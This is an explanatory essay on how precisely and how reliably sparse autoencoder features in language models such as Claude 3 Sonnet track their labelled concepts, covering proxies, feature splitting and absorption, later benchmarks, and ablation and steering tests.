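The top of the fraction is the probability of the string in text of the relevant kind, and the bottom is its probability in the training text as a whole. A positive score means that the string is more likely in the relevant kind of text than in the training text overall. They estimated $P(s)$ by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in $s$, as if tokens occurred independently. A feature may respond partly to the preceding tokens, so each token gets the highest score among several strings that end with it.

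For base64, the numerator treats each character as a random draw from the 64 base64 characters, each with probability 1/64, and gives any other character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Checking only whether the text uses base64 characters wouldn't work, because English words use them too. As random base64, "the" has a probability of (1/64)³, or about 0.000004. If it makes up 3% of ordinary tokens, its score is ln(0.000004/0.03), or about −9, so it doesn't count as base64.

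Real Arabic isn't a random sequence of letters, so for Arabic script they used Bayes' rule, which gives $P(s\mid A)=P(A\mid s)\,P(s)/P(A)$. The probability of the string then cancels:

$$\ln\frac{P(s\mid A)}{P(s)}=\ln\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(A)}$$

The rest is easy to compute because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic script in its own blocks. Bricken and colleagues set $P(A\mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string comes from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. With $P(A)$ at 0.0013, the two possible scores are about 6.6 and −16.4. For whole characters, the proxy therefore only checks whether the text is in Arabic script.

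The tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter in two, so some tokens hold only part of a character. For these tokens, Bricken and colleagues sampled occurrences and counted how often they belonged to Arabic script. A fragment scored on its own gets a positive score whenever that share exceeds 0.13%, so a cut-off at zero would count some fragments as Arabic even though they mostly come from other scripts. The proxy makes the opposite error with punctuation, treating a comma as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. It isn't clear which error is larger.

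### Counting tokens and weighing activations

By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so it is about 620 times more common among the active tokens (0.81/0.0013 ≈ 623). Its share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when the activation is above 5.

An enrichment of 620 leaves little doubt that the feature responds to Arabic script, but it is a poor guide to whether the feature also responds to anything else. When a concept is rare, a feature can be enriched hundreds of times over and still fire mostly on other text. Here, a feature that fired only on Arabic would have an enrichment of 769, and even this feature's weakest activations are enriched about 190-fold, although three-quarters of them are on other text. Precision, which is 81% here, is the relevant measure for judging polysemanticity.

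The feature is still far more specific to Arabic than the neurons are. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are well suited to sharing a neuron because a text is rarely in two of them at once.

They also plotted the feature's activations weighted by strength, so that a token with an activation of 6 counts twelve times as much as one with 0.5. Most of the total activation turned out to come from Arabic script. Weighting is bound to flatter a feature whose errors are mostly weak. The following example uses the three published percentages, with the rest invented to fit them:

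| Activation | Active tokens | Of these, Arabic | Average strength | Total activation | Of this, on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely active | 200 | 50 (25%) | 0.5 | 100 | 25 |
| Up to 5 | 200 | 172 (86%) | 3 | 600 | 516 |
| Above 5 | 600 | 588 (98%) | 7 | 4,200 | 4,116 |
| All | 1,000 | 810 (81%) | | 4,900 | 4,657 (95%) |

Nearly a fifth of the active tokens are not Arabic, but they account for only a twentieth of the activation.

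Someone asking what the feature contributes to the model's predictions has some reason to prefer the weighted figure, but someone who sees the feature fire and wants to know whether the text is Arabic needs the count of tokens. In the example, that person could raise precision from 81% to 98% by ignoring activations below 5, but would then miss 222 of the 810 Arabic tokens, about 27%.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

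The DNA feature fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. All 10 random examples with activations above 6 were DNA sequences. This is encouraging, but with only 10 examples, as much as 26% of the text that activates the feature this strongly could still be something else, at 95% confidence.

At lower activations the feature often fired where the proxy found no DNA. In a sample of these disagreements, Bricken and colleagues found that the text was DNA in all but two cases, so the proxy had been too strict. It scores only strings of at least two tokens, because a single token like "CAT" may or may not be DNA. One stray character can also sharply lower a string's score. Suppose that two three-letter tokens each make up a millionth of the training text. As random DNA, the six letters have a probability of (1/4)⁶, and the score is about 19. If a space with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ separates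 the triplets, as in "TGG AGT", the score drops to about −4.

One of the disagreements between the feature and the proxy is more debatable. The feature fired on the punctuation before "TCT" in "5'-TCT", a conventional way of marking one end of a DNA strand. Bricken and colleagues count this in the feature's favor because DNA should come next, and because switching the feature off worsened the model's predictions of the following letters. That seems reasonable, but it implicitly changes the concept from "this is DNA" to "this is DNA, or DNA comes next". Overruling the proxy by eye also brings back some of the judgment it was meant to replace.

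The proxy for base64 was too broad. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also score as base64, although the dictionary has a separate feature for them. Bricken and colleagues attribute the weak correlation (0.38) between the base64 feature and its proxy mostly to this breadth. A broad proxy makes the feature look more precise than it is, since any firing on hexadecimal would count as a hit, whereas a proxy that is too strict makes a feature look less precise.

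Some of the disagreement between the Hebrew feature and its proxy comes from the feature itself. When the feature fires strongly on text the proxy rejects, that text is often just a space or a punctuation mark. But it also fires weakly on text that isn't Hebrew, especially other languages with their own scripts.

### Concepts that no program can check

No list of characters picks out text about fantasy games, and most features that people care about are closer to that than to Arabic script. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues therefore replaced the proxy with a language model. They gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed label and text on which the feature had fired, with the relevant part highlighted, and asked for a score from 0 to 3:

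| Score | How the label relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to a part of the passage away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | A clean fit to the highlighted text |

They did this for about 1,000 activations of each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They checked some of the scores by hand. As with the Arabic feature, they chose features with straightforward meanings, in this case to make the automatic scoring more reliable.

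Opus judged text that activated a feature strongly to be highly consistent with the feature's label, and the scores fell as the activations weakened, as they had in the one-layer model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones are also on references to other monuments, nearby attractions and similar bridges. The brain sciences feature fires on neuroscience books and courses, as well as on cognitive science, psychology and related philosophy.

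A graded scale suits this question better than a yes or no because it separates near misses from text unrelated to the label. Averaging the scores would lose that distinction. A feature that always scores 2 has one slightly imprecise meaning, but a feature that scores 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 the rest has the same average and may well have two unrelated meanings. Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting how often each score occurred at each activation level.

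Opus rated only text on which the feature had fired, so the four features' results would not reveal whether it was inclined to find a connection and scored everything generously. The comparison of random features with neurons partly guards against this, since Opus used the same rubric there and gave neurons from the preceding layer significantly lower scores.

For some features, Templeton and colleagues wrote their own test inputs. One feature fires when a Python program contains the misspelled variable name "rihgt". It also fires on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on a division by zero, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence about walking directions. Another fires on the name of a function that adds two numbers, but not on the same name when the function multiplies them. It also fires on the name of a second function that adds by calling the first. The inputs being compared differ very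 little, so these tests rule out rival labels such as "typos" or "function names" much more convincingly than a rubric could, though they can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought to test.

### Why weak activations stray from the label

Off-topic firing at weak activations is a problem for the claim that features are monosemantic only if it has the wrong cause. Templeton and colleagues list several possibilities, which have different implications:

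| Possible cause | Text expected at weak activations | If it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Strength reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present | Text where the concept was a reasonable guess | The feature has one meaning |
| The feature fires most on central examples and less on related ones | Near misses, such as other landmarks in San Francisco | It has one meaning with blurred edges |
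| Interference between concepts inside the model | Text with some other concept strongly present | The model itself partly confuses them |
| An imperfect dictionary | Much the same as for interference | A better autoencoder might find a cleaner feature |
| A slightly wrong label | Text that fits some other description | The feature may have one meaning, but not the supposed one |

The Arabic figures fit well with the idea that activation strength tracks the model's confidence that the text is Arabic. A barely active feature would then often be wrong, and a 25% chance of Arabic is still strong evidence when Arabic makes up only 0.13% of tokens. Bricken and colleagues chose log-likelihoods for their proxies because they expected features to track them. Confidence is a less convincing explanation for the transit infrastructure feature's weak response to instructions about which through-holes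 to use for mechanical parts. A large language model is unlikely to have mistaken a screw hole for a tunnel, so a distant relation between the two seems a better explanation.

Interference and an imperfect dictionary are hard to tell apart because they work through the same arithmetic. Suppose that a concept is present at strength $c$, that its direction has cosine similarity $\kappa$ with the direction the feature detects, and that the feature subtracts an offset $b$ before firing. Its activation is then

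$$f=\max(0,\;\kappa c-b)$$

With $b$ = 1 and $c$ = 10, the feature's own concept, at a similarity of 0.9, produces an activation of 8. An unrelated concept with a similarity of 0.2 produces an activation of 1. The overlap might exist because the model has packed its concepts too tightly, or because the autoencoder has learned a slightly wrong direction. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the second may sometimes have happened. In either case, the feature fires weakly on text where a different concept is strongly present.

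The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell interference from relatedness. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions consistently have related meanings. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might therefore respond to other San Francisco landmarks because the model uses it to represent them, or only because their directions are close to the bridge's.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same text, and its matching Arabic feature was more specific than the first model's at activations between 0 and 1. If the first feature's stray firings came only from real uncertainty about whether a text was Arabic, the second model should have been about equally uncertain. At least some of the stray firing therefore looks like an accident of one model or one autoencoder. But this is a single pair of features, and neither paper measured how much each cause contributes.

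### Do weak activations matter?

Both groups reply that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on what the model does. This argument is solid for the one-layer model, where features feed almost directly into the scores of the next tokens, so doubling an activation doubles its effect on those scores, apart from a rescaling step. If a feature adds 0.5 to a token's score per unit of activation, it multiplies the odds of that token by 1.28 at an activation of 0.5 and by 33 at an activation of 7. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature, the model's predictions did change more where the feature had been more active.

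In Claude 3 Sonnet, many layers lie between the features and the output. Bricken and colleagues had already conceded that for larger models the argument rests on "a lot of conjectures and heuristic arguments". Continuity guarantees that an activation close enough to zero has almost no effect, but it doesn't establish how close that is. If a later neuron switched fully on once a feature's activation passed 1, activations of 1.5 and 8 could have the same effect. Weak activations might also add up, since as many as 300 features were active at an average token in the Sonnet autoencoders.

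Templeton and colleagues offer some further evidence that weak activations are dispensable. Setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without substantially worsening the reconstruction. But reconstruction error is a lenient test of this, because it squares the errors. Dropping an activation of 0.5 adds roughly 0.25 to the squared error, while dropping one of 7 adds roughly 49. Removing weak activations would therefore barely change the reconstruction error even if the model made some use of them.

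The reply also doesn't help with monitoring a model for a particular concept, which is one of the uses Bricken and colleagues propose for features. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the Arabic feature was active at all would be wrong about one time in five, and raising the threshold would make it miss more real cases. The right threshold would be much harder to find for a concept such as deception, which can't be checked against a Unicode block.

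### Later tests

Later researchers looked for ways to test specificity without picking features one at a time. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) introduced PS-Eval, a test with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word with several meanings. In half of the pairs, the word means the same thing in both sentences. In the other half, it has different meanings, such as "space" for the universe and "space" for a gap between teeth. They trained autoencoders on the small model GPT-2 and recorded which feature was most active on the word in each sentence. A good autoencoder should have the same top feature when the meanings match and different ones when they don't.

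Larger dictionaries did better up to a point, after which the gains leveled off. The newer designs that improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not do better. The ordinary ReLU autoencoder had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, which is one proposed fix for stray weak activations. But PS-Eval measures only the most active feature, so it could easily miss an improvement among the weak ones.

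The F1 scores also need a baseline. If an autoencoder had one feature for each word and ignored meaning altogether, every pair would share a top feature. Recall would be 100%, precision 50% and F1 about 0.67. It is debatable whether such a feature would even be polysemantic, since it would respond to exactly one thing, the word. (The "specificity" that Minegishi and colleagues report is the statisticians' version, meaning the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. It was higher in deeper layers.)

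Other work uses the whole range of activations instead of the top feature. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, noted that nobody had quantitatively compared how activations differ between concepts in autoencoders and in the underlying models. They proposed a score based on the Jensen–Shannon measure of how far apart two distributions are. A unit's value on such a measure rises as its activations for different concepts overlap less. This approach takes weak activations into account, but somebody still has to supply the concepts.

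Filus and Pokuciński dispense with labels. For any two images that activate a feature, they take the sets of features active on each, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and compute the overlap:

$$J=\frac{|B_1\cap B_2|}{|B_1\cup B_2|}$$

If two images each activate 10 features and share 4 of them, their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. A feature's score is its average overlap over up to 1,000 pairs of images. A feature for birds' wings should usually fire alongside those for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic feature should fire alongside a more varied set. That works for concepts that always appear in similar surroundings. A feature that responded perfectly to the color red, on fire engines, strawberries and sunsets, could score badly despite having a single meaning. The score also counts a feature as active only when it exceeds its own average activation in the training data, so the weakest firings, which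 caused most of the problems in 2023 and 2024, may not be counted.

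## When the concept is present, does the feature fire?

A feature that fired only on a single Arabic word would have perfect precision for Arabic script but would miss almost all the Arabic in the training text. Sensitivity is how often a feature fires when its concept is present. It takes more work to measure than precision because the text on which a feature fires doesn't include the cases it missed. Researchers have to find examples of the concept by other means and then check whether the feature fired on them.

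### What a correlation of 0.74 means

Bricken and colleagues summarized how well their Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 features agreed with the corresponding proxies as Pearson correlations, which mix sensitivity with precision. To see how, suppose that the feature and the proxy are each simply on or off at every token. The concept covers a share $c$ of tokens, the feature fires on a share $q$, and both are on for a share $b$. The correlation is then

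$$r=\frac{b-cq}{\sqrt{c(1-c)\,q(1-q)}}\approx\frac{b}{\sqrt{cq}}=\sqrt{\frac{b}{q}\cdot\frac{b}{c}}$$

The approximation is good when $c$ and $q$ are both small. The correlation is then roughly the square root of the product of precision ($b/q$) and sensitivity ($b/c$). A correlation of 0.74 could equally mean 100% precision and 55% sensitivity or the reverse.

| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Some known reasons for disagreement |
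|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The proxy rejects DNA that contains spaces or punctuation; the feature can start a few tokens late |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | The feature fires weakly on other scripts; another feature covers the first halves of split letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal; another feature covers digits |

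For Arabic, the published precision of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68% (0.74² ÷ 0.81). That is only a rough guess, because activations vary in strength, which affects the correlation. A feature that fired on every Arabic token and nothing else, but at strength 1 on half the tokens and strength 5 on the rest, would have a correlation of only 0.83 with a perfect proxy.

Errors in the proxies also lower the correlations. The DNA feature is probably more sensitive than 0.80 suggests. Where Bricken and colleagues found the proxy on and the feature off, the text was DNA, but the feature came on at the next token. A short delay is reasonable, since the first few letters of a DNA sequence could be the start of something else.

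### Several features for one concept

The Arabic feature's misses follow a pattern. In a random set of examples, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the second token and a third feature fires on the first. If every letter in a text were split this way, the main feature could respond to every letter and still miss half of the tokens.

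Bricken and colleagues connect such families of features with feature splitting, and their base64 features show how splitting creates gaps in when a feature fires. The single base64 feature in the dictionary of 512 seems to fire on every base64 token. Of the three that replace it in the dictionary of 4,096, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Letters and digits are split because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into one token, so a token with a single digit can't come before another digit. The digit feature accordingly gives much less support to digits as the next token. Someone who labelled the letter feature "base64" would count it as failing when it doesn't fire on digits, although it follows a real distinction in the text.

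A single feature can split into many. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. A feature for "the" in mathematical prose splits into one for machine learning, which promotes words like "classifier", and one for abstract algebra, which promotes words like "subgroup". In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest.

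Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize it. If so, a feature's low sensitivity to a broad concept may just mean that several related features represent the concept. But then the sensitivity of any one feature depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, and anyone who wants to detect the concept has to find the other features too. Tracking how features split isn't enough to find them, because features sometimes also merge from one dictionary to the next.

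### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

Templeton and colleagues did not try to establish sensitivity for their first four example features. They explain that it was harder to quantify because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. They add that many features may represent something narrower than the visualizations reveal, in which case text chosen to match the label wouldn't reliably activate the feature.

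"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports one basic check. The model was given the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in other languages, with any English in parentheses removed. The six examples shown are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In all of them, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly and had the highest average activation of any feature.

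This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on the English name, or even on the Latin alphabet. It also shows that the feature not only fires on a plain description of the bridge but is the dictionary's main response to it. It is much weaker evidence of how often the feature misses the bridge. Even if the six sentences were a random sample of references to the bridge, a perfect score would be compatible with a sensitivity as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. They are also far from random, since an encyclopedia's opening sentence includes the bridge's name, a description and its location, which makes it about the easiest case there could be. A passing mention in a novel, or "the bridge" in a conversation between two people in San Francisco, would be a harder test.

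Anthropic told the public that the feature was "sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". This is fair in the everyday sense, since the feature responds to the bridge in several languages, but nobody had measured its sensitivity in the technical sense, which is how often it fires when the bridge is mentioned.

### Anthropic's follow-up test

Two months later, three Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, tried to measure this for the same four showcase features. They reported the results in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They searched ordinary text for each concept instead of writing new text about it. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the concept's relevance to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers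 then checked whether the feature fired anywhere in the relevant snippets.

Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare for the method to give enough data. The other three features mostly did not fire on the relevant snippets, even those that Claude rated as highly relevant and that looked relevant when people checked samples. The brain sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage, rated 10 by Claude, about why nerve fibers fail to grow through scar tissue. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit infrastructure feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.

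These misses are more striking because a single active token among 128 would have counted as a success. But the labels may have been too broad. Claude searched for "transit infrastructure" in general, and the feature may respond to something narrower that is common among its strongest examples.

Turner and colleagues also compared the showcase features with every other feature in the dictionary on the snippets rated 9 or 10. The showcase features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% for sensitivity, but were far from the most sensitive. For tourist attractions, a feature for the *history* of such attractions fired in every snippet. For brain sciences, the most responsive feature seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people, which is a different concept. For transit infrastructure, the researchers couldn't tell what the most responsive feature meant.

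Feature splitting seems to explain part of this. Another feature often fired near the word "brain" where the brain sciences feature did not. But the researchers found no combination of interpretable features that covered every clear instance of a concept, and they warn that the dictionary may not capture all of Claude 3 Sonnet's knowledge of these topics.

Some concepts have no specific feature in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but in their largest dictionary they found features for only about 60% of them. For each search, they gave the model a short phrase naming the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Sonnet explain them. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. They also searched for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became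 more likely than not to have a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency reached a threshold slightly below one over the number of features that fire. In the largest dictionary about 12 million features fire, so the threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Rarer concepts may still be represented by combinations of broader features, as New York City could be by "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

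### Feature absorption

Feature splitting leaves gaps that make some sense. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe less orderly gaps caused by what they call feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on particular cases because a more specific feature fires in its place.

"A is for Absorption" (2024) tests this with an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave the small open model Gemma 2 2B prompts with worked examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations at the word to be spelled. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on these activations for each letter. The probes showed how much information about first letters was available. For each probe, the researchers then found the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to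 the probe's, using Google DeepMind's published autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

No autoencoder's features performed as well as the probes. First-letter features tended to have high precision but low sensitivity in sparser autoencoders, and low precision but high sensitivity in autoencoders that allowed more features to fire at once.

One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. What fired instead was a feature for the word "short" in its various forms. Chanin and colleagues showed in three steps that this second feature was also carrying the information about the letter:

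1. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. This was only about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".
2. When they removed the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S over other letters fell far more than when they removed any other feature.
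3. When they first took out the part of the feature's direction that pointed along the probe, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why an autoencoder would learn this. Chanin and colleagues built a toy example in which known concepts have perpendicular directions. A general concept is present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always together with the general one. If each concept has its own feature, which fires at strength 1, the average L1 penalty for the pair is λ(0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) = 0.30λ. The specific feature can instead point along the diagonal between the two directions and fire alone, at strength √2, whenever both concepts are present. This lowers the penalty to λ(0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41) = 0.27λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

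The trained autoencoder learned the second, absorbing arrangement. When the two concepts occurred independently, it recovered both correctly. In the absorbing arrangement, the general feature does not fire in a fifth of the cases where its concept is present, so its sensitivity is 80%. Its precision is still 100%, so even careful inspection of the text on which it fires would not reveal the problem.

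To measure absorption in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but for which no feature for that letter fired. They allowed for ordinary splitting, such as separate features for "L" and "l". They counted a case as absorption only if one other feature affected the model's spelling much more than any other did and pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The effect of size is expected, since a larger dictionary has room for more features for single words.

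The absorption count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept and cases where the main feature fires only weakly. The method also doesn't work in roughly the last third of the model, where the letter information has already moved to another token. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption. Every word determines its first letter, so any feature for a single word could absorb this information, whereas a concept like sarcasm has no list of words that guarantee it.

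### Board games

Studying models of board games also avoids arguments about whether a concept is present. In chess, a program can work out from the moves whether, say, a white knight is on a certain square, so it can check every instance in which a feature for that fact should fire. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Adam Karvonen and colleagues built measures of this kind from chess and Othello board positions. They applied these measures only to models of the games, so the results can show whether a training method recovers known concepts, but not how sensitive the features of a general language model like Claude 3 Sonnet are.

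### Writing new text for each feature

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test thousands of language-model features without a list of concepts or feature labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it, including ten from among those that activate it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for ten new passages that kept whatever the examples had in common. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

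The test deliberately omits the feature's label. In early trials, adding an automatically written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general. When a test relies on a label, it is also hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a bad label or an unreliable feature. The test without labels approximates the sensitivity a feature would have with a perfect label, one that covers exactly what the feature's examples share.

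The obvious objection is that a silent feature might just mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable text. To check, Tian and colleagues had people judge 102 passages, each next to real activating examples for a feature, without knowing where the passage came from:

| Source of the passage | Number | How people judged it |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature stayed silent | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples; one passage "unrelated" |
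| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The silent passages did almost as well as real ones, so poor writing is unlikely to have caused most of the misses. But people can overlook what a feature responds to. The raters of features in Pythia-70M tended to notice topics and miss grammar, and a passage with the right topic and the wrong grammar could easily have passed as indistinguishable from a real one here. Position can matter too. Eight features with high interpretability scores never fired on their new passages, and for three of these, this may be because the passages began with the text meant to activate them, leaving no earlier context.

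The main results come from an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the same Gemma model that Chanin and colleagues used. Most features scored well on sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 (about 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among features that were easy to explain, but a high interpretability score was only weak evidence against it, since the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity across all the features tested was just 0.24.

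These figures probably overstate how reliable the dictionary's features are. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and that still fired on at least 90% of those examples once they were shortened. Of 10,000 features sampled, 2,061 met both conditions. The rest fired too rarely or depended too much on longer context, and there is little reason to expect them to be more reliable.

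Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they tested, including Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Splitting alone wouldn't obviously produce this result. If a feature for "fruit" became a feature for "watermelon", its examples and the new passages would all be about watermelons, so its sensitivity could stay at 1.

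For the same reason, an average of 0.86 doesn't conflict with Anthropic's finding that its showcase features mostly didn't fire when their concept was present. A feature that fires only on watermelons but is labelled "fruit" could score 100% on the test by Tian and colleagues and still miss most snippets that Claude rated as relevant to fruit. Together, the two results suggest that most common features respond fairly reliably to something, often something narrower than the label.

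### Do misses count against monosemanticity?

A feature can miss some instances of a concept and still, it seems, meet the definition of monosemantic. For example, a feature that fires on half of all Arabic text and on nothing else responds to only one concept.

The reply is that misses show the label is wrong. If a feature labelled "brain sciences" doesn't fire on most neuroscience, then it isn't a brain sciences feature. Both arguments can be correct, because one is about the feature and the other is about its label. But researchers always claimed that their showcase features stood for *named* concepts, and that claim requires the label to be right. Turner and colleagues come close to conceding this in their note when they urge caution in talking about features whose activations may be only subtly related to a concept.

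How much a wrong label matters depends on whether a better one exists. "Letters in base64" is a good concept, so a feature relabeled that way is still monosemantic. "Starts with S, except for the word 'short'" is harder to accept as a single concept. If such exceptions are allowed, any set of tokens can count as one concept, and every feature would be monosemantic. If they aren't, no single concept fits the S feature exactly, even though it may never fire on a word that starts with another letter.

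Absorption also weakens the simple argument because another feature takes on the missing concept. The "short" feature fires on one word, so judged by its activations it is as monosemantic as a feature can be. But its direction adds both the meaning of "short" and the fact that the word starts with S, and the model uses the second to spell. A feature's failure to fire when its concept is present can therefore be a sign that another feature has two effects, which no test of when either feature fires would detect.

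## What did steering features, including Golden Gate Claude, show about their meaning?

Chanin and colleagues discovered the second role of the "short" feature only by removing it and watching the model's spelling change. Tests of how a feature affects the output were part of the case for monosemanticity from the start. Anthropic's researchers used mild interventions in the one-layer model and much stronger ones in Claude 3 Sonnet. The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments led to a public demonstration called Golden Gate Claude.

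### Logit weights, ablation and pinned sampling

The simplest test is a calculation. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues computed the logit weights of feature $i$ as

$$\mathbf{w}_i=\mathbf{d}_i\,W_{\text{down}}\,\pi L\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, $W_{\text{down}}$ carries the activity of the 512 neurons onward, and $W_{\text{unembed}}$ turns the result into one score per token. Between these two steps, the model rescales its activations, which $\pi L$ approximates by removing the mean and applying fixed scaling factors. Adding the same number to every score leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so Bricken's team shifted each feature's weights to give them a median of zero.

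The Arabic feature's weights are near zero for most tokens. A much smaller group of tokens, consisting of Arabic characters and fragments of them, has much higher weights. The neuron that best matches the feature promotes many Russian and Korean tokens instead. The DNA feature's top tokens are all combinations such as AGT and GCC. The base64 feature's weights separate less cleanly, which makes sense because a token like "fr" can be part of a base64 string but is also an abbreviation for French.

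The activations of the matching Arabic features in the two separately trained models correlate at 0.91, but their logit weights agree less well, because the weights clustered around zero are largely unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these weights are interference, which the model would ideally set to zero. If so, a feature's effect on most of the vocabulary is small and has little to do with its meaning.

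Logit weights can overstate what a feature does. They might be too small to matter, or the feature might fire only where other features make the same tokens very unlikely. The approximation of the rescaling step might also be poor. Ablation avoids these problems by removing the feature from a running model. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model up to the feature's layer, subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, and ran the rest of the model. In one example where the Arabic feature was active throughout, the model then predicted all the Arabic tokens less well and the period better. In the examples they show, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

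Unlike ablation, which tests what a feature contributes where it is naturally active, pinned sampling tests whether a feature can produce its effect on text unrelated to its concept. The researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, a list that even this weak model can be expected to continue. They then held the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation while the model wrote more. They report that text generated with pinned features matches the features' interpretations.

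For the features that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail, the three tests together give good evidence that the model uses those features roughly as their labels suggest.

Bricken's group also tested the dictionary as a whole by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as deleting the layer's activity, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. These figures measure how much of the layer's contribution the features capture together. They do not show whether each feature has one meaning, since the layer's own neurons recover 100% and are highly polysemantic.

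### Which features produced "Sacramento"?

Ablation also gave some of the best evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento, and the most likely wrong capital was Albany. They removed features one at a time and measured how much this changed the gap between the two answers' scores. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

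They then changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. This pattern is hard to explain unless the labels are at least roughly right. The features were also acting at their natural strengths. Templeton and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the most influential features mainly reflected the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

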